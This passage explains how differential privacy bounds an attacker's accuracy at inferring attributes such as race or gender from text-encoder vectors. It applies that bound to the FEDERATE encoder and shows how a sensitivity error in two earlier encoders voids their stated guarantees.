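The definition doesn't mention a probe, but it limits what any probe can achieve. Take a balanced attribute with values 0 and 1, and let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of seeing the vector *o* from people with each value. Both are averages of Pr[M(x) = o] over the texts such people write. No text is more than e^ε times as likely as another to produce *o*, so p₁ is at most e^ε p₀. By Bayes' rule,

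Pr[Z = 1 | o] = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀) ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The same limit holds for Z = 0, so the attacker's best guess is right with at most this probability for any vector. The attacker's accuracy therefore can't exceed this limit, regardless of computing power or the number of labelled examples.

Prior knowledge sets the starting odds of an attribute, and the vector can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, whatever they are. The last column below applies this limit to a diagnosis that 1% of people have.

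| ε | Accuracy ceiling, balanced attribute | Highest probability of the 1% diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

An attacker can reach the accuracy ceiling for some encoders. For example, an encoder that outputs only the attribute, flipped with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), satisfies the definition and allows exactly that accuracy.

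The guarantee also limits how useful the vector can be, because it protects the task label too. Stadler and colleagues prove that differential privacy implies least privilege with the same parameter, when both are expressed in powers of 2. In the setting of their theorem, least privilege therefore can't be the alternative to differential privacy that some researchers had hoped for, one that sacrifices less usefulness.

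### What the guarantee adds to FEDERATE

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that FEDERATE satisfies the definition. The absolute values of each rescaled vector's coordinates add up to 1, so the coordinates of two such vectors can differ by at most 2 in total. This maximum is called the L1 sensitivity. FEDERATE adds Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to each coordinate. With this noise, moving a vector by a total distance of *t* changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εt/2). Since *t* is at most 2, this factor is at most e^ε.

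The researchers tried values of ε from 8 to 20. Even at 8, an attacker could predict a balanced attribute with 99.97% accuracy without violating the guarantee, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The claim that FEDERATE hides race or gender therefore depends on the leakage measured with probes, and a probe's failure to find an attribute doesn't show that the attribute is absent.

The noise makes attacks harder in practice. At ε = 8 it averages 0.25 in size per coordinate, while the coordinates of a rescaled vector with 100 numbers average 0.01. With noise alone, a probe predicted race from the tweets with 60.6% accuracy at ε = 8 and 67.7% at ε = 16. But the theorem doesn't explain accuracy as low as 60.6%, and a better probe could exceed that without contradicting the theorem.

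To guarantee that leakage is no higher than the 61.74% measured for FEDERATE on the tweets, ε would have to be about 0.48, which means noise nearly 17 times as large as at ε = 8. An encoder with that much noise might not be useful. On the biographies, reducing ε from 16 to 8 already lowered FEDERATE's accuracy at predicting occupations from 77.9% to 64.8%.

The guarantee also covers only a single release. If a person sends two texts, each with fresh noise, the limits for the pair of vectors are calculated from 2ε instead of ε.

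### An error in the noise

A formal guarantee also depends on a correct calculation. Maheshwari and colleagues found a mistake in the privacy analyses of two earlier text encoders, by Lyu and colleagues (2020) and Plant and colleagues (2021). Both encoders rescale each coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, and the analyses assume that two vectors can then differ by at most 1 in total. But each coordinate can differ by 1, so the total can reach *D*, the number of coordinates, as it does for the vectors (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0).

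The encoders therefore add too little noise by a factor of *D*, and the true ε is *D* times the stated one. With 768 coordinates, a stated ε of 0.1 would mean a true ε of 76.8, and the accuracy ceiling would rise from 52.5% to almost 100%. Maheshwari and colleagues call the corrected guarantees "essentially void".

A probe can expose such a mistake, but a probe at chance level would not confirm the stated guarantee. If ε were 0.1, no attacker could expect to exceed 52.5% accuracy on a balanced attribute, so a probe that reached 60% on enough new people would disprove the guarantee.
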